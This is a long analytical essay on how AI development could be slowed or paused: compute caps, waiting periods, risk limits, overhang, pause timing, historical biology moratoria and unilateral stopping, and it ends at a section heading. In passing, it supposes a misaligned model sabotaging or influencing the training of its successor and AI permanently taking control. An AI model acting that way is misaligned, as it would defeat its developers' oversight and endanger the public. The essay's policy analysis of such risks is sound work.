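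Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, while smaller-scale research continued. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Researchers can spend the six weeks testing ideas and improving their data, so the delayed run produces a better model than it would have at the original date.

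To stop the research too, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests letting companies use their compute only to answer outside customers' requests and making them leave the rest idle. An auditor could enforce this without judging what any experiment is for. The rule would still have gaps, since companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The AI Futures Project wants the rule only until there are others ready that would allow training to resume.

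A cap on training compute is milder. It lets companies keep training new models but limits the number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) in each run. Epoch AI, in an essay with writers from Google DeepMind, finds such caps practical because companies decide roughly how much compute to use before a run starts, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. But total training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, as the essay also explains.

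One reason is that some kinds of training improve a model far more per operation than others. OpenAI's o1 probably needed less than 10% more training compute than GPT-4o, the model Epoch AI thinks it was based on, yet it scored 77% on a hard science test where GPT-4o scored 48%. Many rules also don't count compute that a company spends outside the final run, for example on training a large model that it then distils into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A company can also make a finished model much more useful without further training by giving it a web browser or programming tools.

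A cap on training compute that works at first will also become looser as algorithms improve. A common estimate in 2024 was that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the cap would achieve after two years what used to take nine times as much compute. The regulator would have to lower the cap by two thirds every year to keep capabilities where they were.

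### Does less compute mean fewer discoveries?

The experiments that lead to better algorithms also need compute, so a government could try to slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He added up the compute used for the experiments in each improvement's original paper, then checked how many of the improvements would have stayed within various caps.

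Even very strict caps, such as the compute that trained GPT-2 or a limit of eight H100s (Nvidia chips that a small laboratory could afford), would have allowed about half of the algorithmic improvements. A quarter of the improvements needed almost no operations because they only made the same calculations run faster, although testing them could take many chips at once. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

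There are some reasons to doubt that conclusion. Barnett counted only published experiments, and a company may test many ideas that fail for each one that works. He also had no data on the leading companies' secret methods or on the later stages of training. And among improvements that needed significant compute, the number of operations has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On this trend, a typical improvement of this kind would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028.

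The forecast in Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, is much more favourable to caps. It uses a measure from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, where length means how long a person would need. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, while research compute also grew at a steady rate. In the model, the two growth rates are proportional:

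growth in task length = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which task length increases when training compute rises by 1%. The fraction λ/β accounts for better algorithms, where λ is how strongly algorithmic progress responds to compute for experiments and β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If all three stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length, so task length would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

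To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms stay the same and only the compute differs. The relationship was fairly close to what they expected, though the curve flattened somewhat for the largest models. They had only two families to study and do not consider the test decisive.

They then applied the formula to OpenAI's own spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Agents would succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. The same formula would apply if a government caused the slowdown.

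The forecast assumes that compute limits progress and the supply of researchers does not. It therefore excludes a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems doing research improve algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the need for compute-heavy experiments as one of the strongest objections to such an explosion. If the objection is right, limits on compute would be very effective, but the runaway acceleration that many people want to prevent would also be less likely.

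Barnett's result can be reconciled with this. A company with a tenth of its former compute could still have made many of the discoveries on his list, but it couldn't have run as many experiments to find out which ideas were worth pursuing. Limiting compute for all of a company's research should therefore slow that research more than his figures suggest, but by a smaller factor than the cut in compute, because researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

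### Dividing up a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a limit of this kind. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours. AI classifiers and people would then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In one example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers.

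Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company in the example would have to cut its research compute by more than three quarters. Like Lifland, they doubt that a year would be enough.

A company could cheat by hiding some of its chips or misreporting what it ran on them. Jobs are also hard to classify when they make a model both safer and more capable. Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, which closes this loophole but penalises some useful safety research. A company might also split into several firms, each with its own allowance, unless the rule treats related firms as one.

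The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would instead require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The project assumes that discoveries from the safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would.

Auditors would have to check that the customers were real. Otherwise an outside firm could pay to generate training data with the company's model and then sell the data back. For this reason companies would also have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Harsh penalties and whistleblower protections together might be enough to enforce this, but the AI Futures Project would prefer auditors with the same access as employees.

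For the 25% of compute, auditors would mostly check that companies published their code and results. This avoids arguments about what counts as safety research, because a company that used the compute to make its models more capable would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. However, companies may keep their best methods out of work they have to publish, and safety research on outdated methods is less useful. The AI Futures Project suggests starting at about 5%, letting companies keep some approved secrets, and raising the minimum if the system works.

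It is less clear that customers need a minimum amount of compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a regulator that can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. Taking it from customers, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a lower-risk case. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point.

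On these figures, reserving a minimum amount of compute for safety research could achieve most of the benefit without delaying new models at all. This depends on how well safety researchers can turn extra compute into lower risk, which Gan had to assume. If they mainly lack time or good ideas, a slowdown would help more than it does in Gan's model.

### When a cap beats a tax

A government could also tax research compute and let companies decide how much to use. If it knew exactly what the compute was worth to them, a tax and a cap could achieve the same result. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that without this knowledge, a cap is better if the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the value of that unit falls, and a tax is better if the harm rises less steeply.

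Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra unit of compute is worth 100 to a company at first, and 1 less for every unit it already uses. The harm from an extra unit starts at zero and rises by 3 for every unit already used. The best amount is 25 units, where the value and harm of an extra unit both equal 75, so the government can cap compute at 25 units or tax it at 75 a unit.

Now suppose the compute is worth 20 more per unit than the government thought. The best amount is really 30. Under the cap the company still uses 25, which is five too few, but under the tax it uses 45, which is 15 too many. The loss to society grows with the square of the error, so the tax does nine times as much damage. If the harm rises by only a third of a unit each time, the result reverses, and the tax misses by five while the cap misses by 15. With straight lines like these, the general rule is:

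loss under the tax ÷ loss under the cap = (slope of harm ÷ slope of value)²

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* applies the same reasoning to AI. If a catastrophe would happen once models pass some level of capability, harm would rise very steeply at that point, which favours a cap. A tax is better suited to harms that grow gradually, such as job losses.

Another advantage of a tax is that the most valuable work continues. But if the companies willing to pay the most are the ones racing to automate AI research, the work that continues may also be the most dangerous. And a fixed tax slows companies less as research compute becomes more valuable.

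The essay therefore recommends a hard cap on each company's yearly research compute and a tax that rises as a company approaches the cap. A separate cap on single training runs would serve as a backstop, since one huge run is harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. The essay gives less support to letting companies trade allowances, as they do for carbon emissions, because compute is more dangerous at a frontier company than the same amount at a start-up, whereas a tonne of carbon does the same damage whoever emits it.

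### A moratorium on data centres

A ban on new data centres would be easier to check than any of the rules above, because compute has to be housed in a building and anyone can see whether a company is constructing one. It would also be the least precise rule. *How should you slow down AI progress* objects that it would restrict the use of AI as much as the research, and would also restrict specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk.

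During a moratorium, a company that considers research more urgent than sales can also move chips from customers to research and continue at full speed for some time. Data centres already under construction may open during the ban, depending on how legislators write it, and companies can replace old chips with faster ones. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a lasting freeze on compute would eventually stop the growth in task length, but a national ban on building data centres would fall well short of such a freeze as long as companies could build in other countries.

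### Why waiting periods buy so little time

Under a waiting period, a company may not use a new model to build more capable ones for some time after training it. This limits the AI used for research rather than the amount of compute. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days at first for models with significantly greater capabilities, and would let an agency lengthen the period substantially. Anthropic is trying 14 days. The AI Futures Project proposed about nine months.

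Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at almost all intellectual work) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because the company keeps using its previous model, which is only slightly worse.

In another example with invented numbers, a company needs eight months to build its next model, and each new model doubles the speed of research. The three models after that take four, two and one months, so the whole series takes 15 months.

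With a two-month wait, the company has to start each of the last three models with an older assistant that works half as fast as the newest one. The older assistant takes two months to do what the newest would have done in one, so the company loses a month on each model and finishes after 18 months. If each model were only 10% faster than the last, the company would lose five or six days per model with a two-month wait. A nine-month wait would delay the original series by nine and a half months.

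Waiting periods therefore have a larger effect the faster AI is improving. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who do not expect an intelligence explosion have less reason to object. It adds that under a long wait, the public would often have a model before its developer could use it for research. The wait would also delay a misaligned model's first chance to sabotage the training of its successor.

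The estimates so far are as follows.

| Measure | Delay | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining six weeks late, once | 2 to 3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
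| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | AI fully automates AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5 to 5 months | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on research compute | About a year | Intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

Estimates of the delay from waiting periods differ mainly because they measure delay to different milestones. Superintelligence is the last milestone, so more waits have added up by then. If 3.5 months is Lifland's figure for a 60-day wait, it is about three weeks shorter than Gould and Bostock's, which is plausible because Lifland's milestone comes earlier. Lifland's figures are also medians from very wide ranges of outcomes.

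These estimates are not independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model of takeoff, the period in which AI research speeds itself up. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a version that forecasts when AI will reach a series of milestones, from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) notes that in the current version compute grows by about 180% a year whatever happens, so if a slowdown also put investors off, the real delay would be longer than estimated.

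The same post shows how much a forecast can depend on how fast AI's judgment improves. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything is July 2027. In ronbodkin's rival model, the date is February 2029, because AI improves only slowly at judging whether a result that looks good in tests has any real value, a skill that is hard to train. When ronbodkin lets this skill improve as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027. In a slower takeoff like the one in ronbodkin's model, each new model would add less to research, so less would be lost by waiting for it.

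For these figures, Lifland also assumes that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A rule limited to models with "significantly greater" capabilities could miss a company that improves its model a little every week. Auditors would also have to decide whether a conversation with the model counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

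The statistician Olle Häggström doubts that a wait as short as Anthropic's can matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he optimistically assumes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Even if all research stopped for 14 days after each generation, the total delay would be only 84 days.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, AI Futures Project forecasters elifland and romeo (2026) consider caps on research compute about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. They would prefer both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has lasting structural benefits. If only one is politically possible, they would take that one.

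### Limiting compute or limiting risk

All these measures slow a careful company as much as a careless one. The AI Futures Project has therefore also proposed limiting the risk each company poses. Several outside assessors, with the same access as an employee, would estimate how likely the company was to cause a catastrophe in the coming months. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a limit.

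Its example starts from a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% risk that AI permanently takes control. The project assumes that regulation could cut the risk to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that allows each of them a risk of roughly 1% a month:

1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) = 42%

At full speed, each company's risk would be about 2.5% a month. But the limit must also depend on how long the takeoff lasts. If the rules stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a limit of 1% a month would allow a total risk of 60%, and the government would have to lower the limit to about 0.6% to bring the total back to 40%. Even that is extremely high by the standards of other industries. For example, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

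A risk limit gives companies better incentives than a limit on compute. If a company catches its model trying to influence the training of its successor, it should stop using that model, not just work more slowly. Under a risk limit, the company would also benefit from choosing a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, and it could move faster while the risk was low and save the delay for later. The AI Futures Project points out that a constant cap on compute instead causes most of its delay at lower levels of capability, where the extra time is less useful.

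Safety-case-based pacing depends on estimates of risk, but Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody can make them well enough yet. He expects assessors to rely on unprincipled judgment while companies press them to approve the next model, so dangerous development would continue "with a stamp of approval".

He also objects to judging one deployment at a time. Spies could steal the methods for building a dangerous model before the company deploys or even finishes it. And if companies plan to stop only when the danger is close, they may be unable to stop quickly enough. Westover wants immediate limits, such as a six-month waiting period or a cap on research compute at 10% of its end-of-2026 level, or at zero, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

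Amodei prefers to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, favours blocking the internal use of risky models over moving compute to other purposes. Their approach would not restrict a company that had made its model safe. A cap on compute would also hold back harmless models if the danger turns out to be years away.

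For now Westover has the better argument. No developer has produced a strong safety case for a highly capable model, and an assessor who cannot tell a monthly risk of 0.5% from one of 5% cannot enforce a limit of 1%. An auditor can at least check a cap by counting chips and hours. A cap is also harder for a government to abuse because it applies equally to every frontier company, whereas under a risk limit an official could punish one company by pressuring its assessors.

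A government could still reward companies for good evidence. One proposal in *How should you slow down AI progress* would give every company the same initial cap on research compute and raise it for any company whose safety case was approved. If the assessors were too lenient, that company could move faster, but only within the higher cap.

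## When to start a pause and when to end it

Most measures that developers and governments could realistically take would delay frontier development by only weeks or months, so their timing matters a great deal.

### The critical window

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* uses the term "critical window" for the range of AI capability in which preparation is most productive and the danger has not yet arrived. For alignment, the window opens when models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for researchers to run useful experiments on them. For unemployment, it may open when the first workers lose their jobs to AI and politicians come under pressure to respond.

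On this view, the time models spend inside the window matters, not the total delay. Suppose models will enter the window in 18 months and take 12 months to cross it (invented numbers). A six-month pause today moves the entry to month 24, but the crossing still takes 12 months. If a regulator instead halves the speed of progress inside the window, the crossing takes 24 months. The essay therefore argues that a slowdown is better if it begins shortly before the window and lasts until models have passed through it.

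Nobody knows where the window begins, and people may not recognise it even when they are in it. The essay therefore proposes limits that regulators can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. It concedes that staying in the window longer gives thieves more time to steal the weights and other developers more time to catch up. If researchers run out of things to learn from the current models, a regulator may also have to let capabilities advance a little before slowing them again.

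### The six-month pause that nobody took

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause of at least six months in the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

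No leading company stopped, and no government required them to. Elon Musk, who had also signed, announced his own AI company in July. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during those six months, though Google was already training one.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. He compares studying alignment on the weak models of that year to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

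The opposing view is that governments needed time too. The letter also called for capable regulators, audits and liability for harm, which take years to create however weak the current models are. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. The US Congress still has not passed a law on frontier models. A company that has never stopped a training run for safety reasons also doesn't know how well it could do so in an emergency.

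This is a good argument for building institutions early, but a weaker one for pausing early. Britain, for example, set up AISI in 2023 without a pause. An early pause can also make a later one harder to get. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that people may conclude the first pause was pointless and refuse to support another when it would help.

### How much the start date matters

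Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, compares an early pause with a late one, using assumed rather than measured figures. He starts from the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and defines the takeoff as the period from the full automation of coding to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Under his own assumptions, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

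Suppose the company pauses for 12 months and moves its research compute into safety. If it starts on the first day, the chance of catastrophe falls to 15%, and no later start lowers it further. Early safety knowledge makes every later model safer, and waiting adds little risk while models are still fairly weak. By about month 17, the current model is so dangerous that prolonging its use adds more risk than the extra research removes.

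The critical-window argument assumes that later research is more productive, so Gan also models that case. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months, and half of what researchers learn at the start is obsolete by the end, the best time to pause is just after month 9. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, only slightly lower than the 30% for a pause on the first day.

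This suggests that once AI research has begun to speed itself up, pausing a few months too early is a much smaller mistake than pausing too late. It does not show that the 2023 letter was right, because the model starts on the day AI automates coding.

### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential for capability gains that builds up while development is held back. If a pause covers only training runs, companies can keep buying chips and finding better algorithms. When the pause ends, they can use all the new chips and algorithms at once.

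*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about sixfold a year. In Gan's scenario, a company's compute grows fourfold a year, in line with the long-run trend in training. Together, these multiply effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) by 6 × 4 = 24 a year, and by the square root of 24, or about 4.9, over six months. The first training run after a six-month pause could therefore use 4.9 times as much effective compute as the last one before it, which would put the company where it would have been without the pause.

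The jump is smaller if the pause also slows research. If *s* is the speed of algorithmic progress during the pause as a share of its normal speed, then:

jump after six months = √4 × 6^(s/2)

| During the six months | Jump in effective compute | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|
| Research and chip purchases continue as normal | 4.9 times | None |
| Research runs at half speed | 3.1 times | 1.7 months |
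| Research stops | 2 times | 3.4 months |
| Research and growth in compute both stop | No jump | 6 months |

The last column shows how far the company is behind its original schedule when training resumes. A pause that stops less creates a larger jump and a shorter delay.

A jump does the most damage just before a critical window. A window that normally takes a year to cross spans a 24-fold increase in effective compute. If a company pauses at the edge of the window and then jumps 4.9-fold, it skips half the window and spends six months in it instead of twelve. The months spent paused may be of some use, but researchers would have spent them with weaker models than those inside the window.

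Overhang also makes a pause harder to maintain. As *How should you slow down AI progress* points out, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper every month, so more developers can do it, and anyone who breaks the rule gains more.

Companies may not be able to use the whole overhang at once. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that a very large training run goes better if engineers have already learned from a somewhat smaller one. New models also speed up later progress by bringing in revenue to pay for chips, attracting talented staff and helping with research, and a pause interrupts all of this. AI Impacts expects progress after a pause to fall between a full catch-up and a return to the old rate, but does not know where. The 4.9 in the example is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

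### Would a pause cause the jump it is meant to prevent?

The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that a pause would probably make a catastrophe more likely, partly because it would limit the feedback engineers get. Engineers make a system safe by finding a fault, trying a correction and checking whether it worked, and during a pause they can do this only on existing models. Belrose points to the years before GPT-3, when alignment researchers had no capable general model to study and produced a lot of theory that later proved of little use.

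Belrose also believed that AI would progress gradually by default, so that people could use each well-tested model to help align the next. After a long pause, the next model might be far more capable than anything they had tested. Most pause proposals don't cover hardware research, and Belrose expected the computing power available for a given price to keep doubling every two and a half years, making it 16 times greater after a decade. Governments could avoid a jump by lifting the limit slowly, but Belrose doubted they would manage this once the issue had become politicised. Some developers would also move to countries with looser rules.

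The hardware part of this argument applies mainly to long pauses, because at Belrose's rate chips improve by only about 15% in six months. Most of the jump in the example above comes from algorithms and spending. AI Impacts says an overhang leads to rapid progress only if the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it. If the limit rises a little at a time, development catches up gradually. Measures that make compute more expensive need not create an overhang.

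Gan's scenario gives some idea of how much a badly managed ending would add to the risk. The 15% figure assumes that the company returns to its original schedule a year late. Since its compute has quadrupled, it can do this by using an eighth of its compute for research instead of half. In a similar case, where the pause starts six weeks later and the company goes back to using half its compute for research, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. On these numbers, the overhang adds to the risk but cancels only a small part of the pause's benefit.

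The point about feedback was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because current models already show many of the faults that researchers want to study. If AI research is now speeding itself up, progress without a pause may not be gradual either. Belrose's doubts about how governments would end a pause are harder to answer, because the replies mostly assume a carefully planned exit.

### Bostrom's model of the best time to launch

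Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having dangerous surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. His model counts only people who are alive today. On average they have 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a chance *x* of disaster, launching immediately raises life expectancy when:

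(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting. Safety research reduces the chance of disaster by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying of other causes. It is worth waiting until another year of research would save fewer expected years of life than the delay would cost. It follows from his assumptions that society should launch once the chance of disaster has fallen to:

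P = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The delays in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Delay if it starts at 20% | Delay if it starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
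|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In a later version, safety research speeds up once there is a finished system to study, then slows as researchers solve the easier problems. For a system that starts with a 20% chance of disaster, the best pause in one scenario is 1.3 years. Bostrom concludes that it is often best to finish the system quickly and then pause before full deployment. This resembles the critical-window argument, but he would often speed up the earlier stages.

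In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's model leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. Bostrom's earlier work found that even very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. Bostrom says he has left their interests for later study and that the model does not by itself support any policy. Häggström still holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a much longer life. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

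Other critics point out that in the simplest version, a 97% chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Almost nobody would agree to the second. Critics also complain that the model includes no estimate of how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence, although such medical progress would greatly reduce the harm of waiting. If death rates fell that far anyway and people cared more about the distant future, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 5.1 years.

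Another problem shown in the table is that the acceptable launch risk in the model is higher when safety research goes slowly, because waiting achieves less. At 10% progress a year, that risk is a 19% chance that everyone dies. A reader who gives any weight to future generations would conclude nearly the opposite, that slow progress is a reason to wait longer.

### Two pauses in biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, covered experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that put genes from animal viruses into bacteria. The moratorium was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had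 a way to contain them. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under rules that matched containment to the estimated danger. For riskier experiments, researchers would use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The participants kept the ban on the most dangerous work. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than scientists had feared.

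This moratorium was narrow, and those who proposed it had planned how to use the time. It also helped that few laboratories could do the work and that no large industry depended on it yet. But the scientists who wanted to resume the research also decided when it was safe, and they largely left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

The second case went less smoothly. In October 2014, after several accidents in government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or better at spreading between mammals through the air. The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and benefits and adopted a policy, which took more than three years. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when its parent department introduced a review process for such experiments. By then, NIH had exempted about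 half of the projects it first stopped.

The pause in funding for gain-of-function research could end once a policy existed, even if nobody had shown that the research was safe, so the dispute continued. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that officials had approved two influenza projects without announcing it, and in May 2025 President Trump again suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

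### How a pause on AI could end

The simplest condition for ending a pause is a fixed date, because everyone can tell when it has arrived. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Nobody knows now whether those five years will be enough.

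Companies have so far preferred to wait until a specific problem is fixed. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026 until new security requirements were in place, and Anthropic is keeping its next models off the market until its misuse filters improve. Such conditions are more useful than a fixed end date, although each company decides for itself whether it has met them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) sets a much higher bar. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. This would meet much of Häggström's demand for consent, but the statement does not name anyone to judge whether a consensus exists. *How should you slow down AI progress* suggests ending a slowdown when further preparation brings little benefit. It also raises the possibility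 of keeping the slowdown in place until AI progress reaches physical limits, at which point no overhang would remain.

Bostrom also considers basing the launch date on test results. In one scenario, repeated safety tests lengthen the average wait from about 1.5 to 3 years and cut the risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years because safe systems pass early, though the average risk rises slightly. In both scenarios, people alive today do better than with a fixed launch date, provided the decision-makers act on the results.

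A single test at the end of a pause isn't enough, because the danger keeps growing afterwards. In Gan's scenario, even with the year-long pause that lowers the total chance of catastrophe to 15%, the monthly risk later exceeds a limit of about 5%. Regulators would therefore need limits on the models that come after the pause.

A pause can also end before anyone has met its conditions. According to AI Impacts, the government may fail to renew an expiring rule, a court may strike it down, or a foreign breakthrough may frighten politicians into repealing it. An agreement between rivals also gets weaker with time, because growing compute shortens the warning each side would have if the other cheated. In Gan's main example, the agreement is worth keeping for only about 19 months. If both sides also commit to safety research and can verify it, that period rises to 25.5 months, far short of Plan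 A's five years.

The opposite danger is that a temporary pause becomes permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom thinks this is least likely when a leading company pauses alone, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last too long, especially if it grew out of a political movement against AI in general. He thinks the risk is greatest with a strictly enforced global ban, under which no country could continue development. Bostrom notes that some people want a very long ban, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent advocates of stopping, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration.

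It matters what happens if nobody acts, because opponents can end a pause that has an expiry date by waiting, and supporters can prolong one that requires a consensus to end by withholding their agreement. A better rule would name the body that decides, set a date for its decision and specify what happens if it fails to make one. AI Impacts recommends deciding in advance what will replace a ceiling on training compute, such as safety tests for each large run or a ceiling that rises gradually. The scientists at Asilomar did something similar when they let most experiments resume under containment rules and kept the ban on the most dangerous ones.

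## Pausing alone or within one country

A company that pauses alone can set its own dates and conditions, but it cannot stop its rivals from carrying on. A government can stop every company in its territory, but it then faces the same problem with other countries.

### When stopping alone lowers the risk

Suppose two equally careful companies are trying to build a valuable but dangerous model. If there is no catastrophe, the first to finish earns 10 and the other 2, or each earns 6 if they finish together. A catastrophe leaves both with nothing. Competition makes them take less care, so the chance of catastrophe is 40% if both carry on and 30% if only one does. If both stop for long enough to do more safety work, it falls to 10%. These numbers are invented. The table shows what each company can expect to earn, with the chance of catastrophe in brackets.

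| | B carries on | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| A carries on | A 3.6, B 3.6 (40%) | A 7, B 1.4 (30%) |
| A stops | A 1.4, B 7 (30%) | A 5.4, B 5.4 (10%) |

A earns more by carrying on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore carry on, and each expects to earn 3.6, although each would expect 5.4 if both stopped. If A stops alone, the total risk falls from 40% to 30%, but A is worse off than if it had carried on.

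Stopping alone can also raise the risk if the rival is more careless, as Roger Dearnaley argues in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He supposes that things go wrong 20% of the time if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and 40% of the time if another company does. On these numbers, the risk doubles if Anthropic stops and a rival takes its place.

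This assumes that a rival is certain to finish. If the chance of that is *q*, and there is no catastrophe otherwise, Anthropic lowers the risk by stopping when:

*q* × 40% < 20%

On Dearnaley's figures, *q* has to be below one half. Some people hope that a company could lower it by stopping publicly, which might push governments or other companies to act. They call this strategy "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Häggström is in favour. Nobody has tested how governments would react, so *q* is mostly a guess.

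A leader can pause for longer if its rival depends on copying it. Suppose B is six months behind A. If B does all its own research, at the speed A was going, A can pause for six months before B catches up. If half of B's progress comes from copying A's newest models and methods, B slows to half speed when A pauses, so A can pause for 12 months. If every six months of safety work cuts A's risk by a quarter, a risk of 20% falls to 15% in the first case and about 11% in the second. A can then resume without having fallen behind B.

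### What the companies proposed and did in 2026

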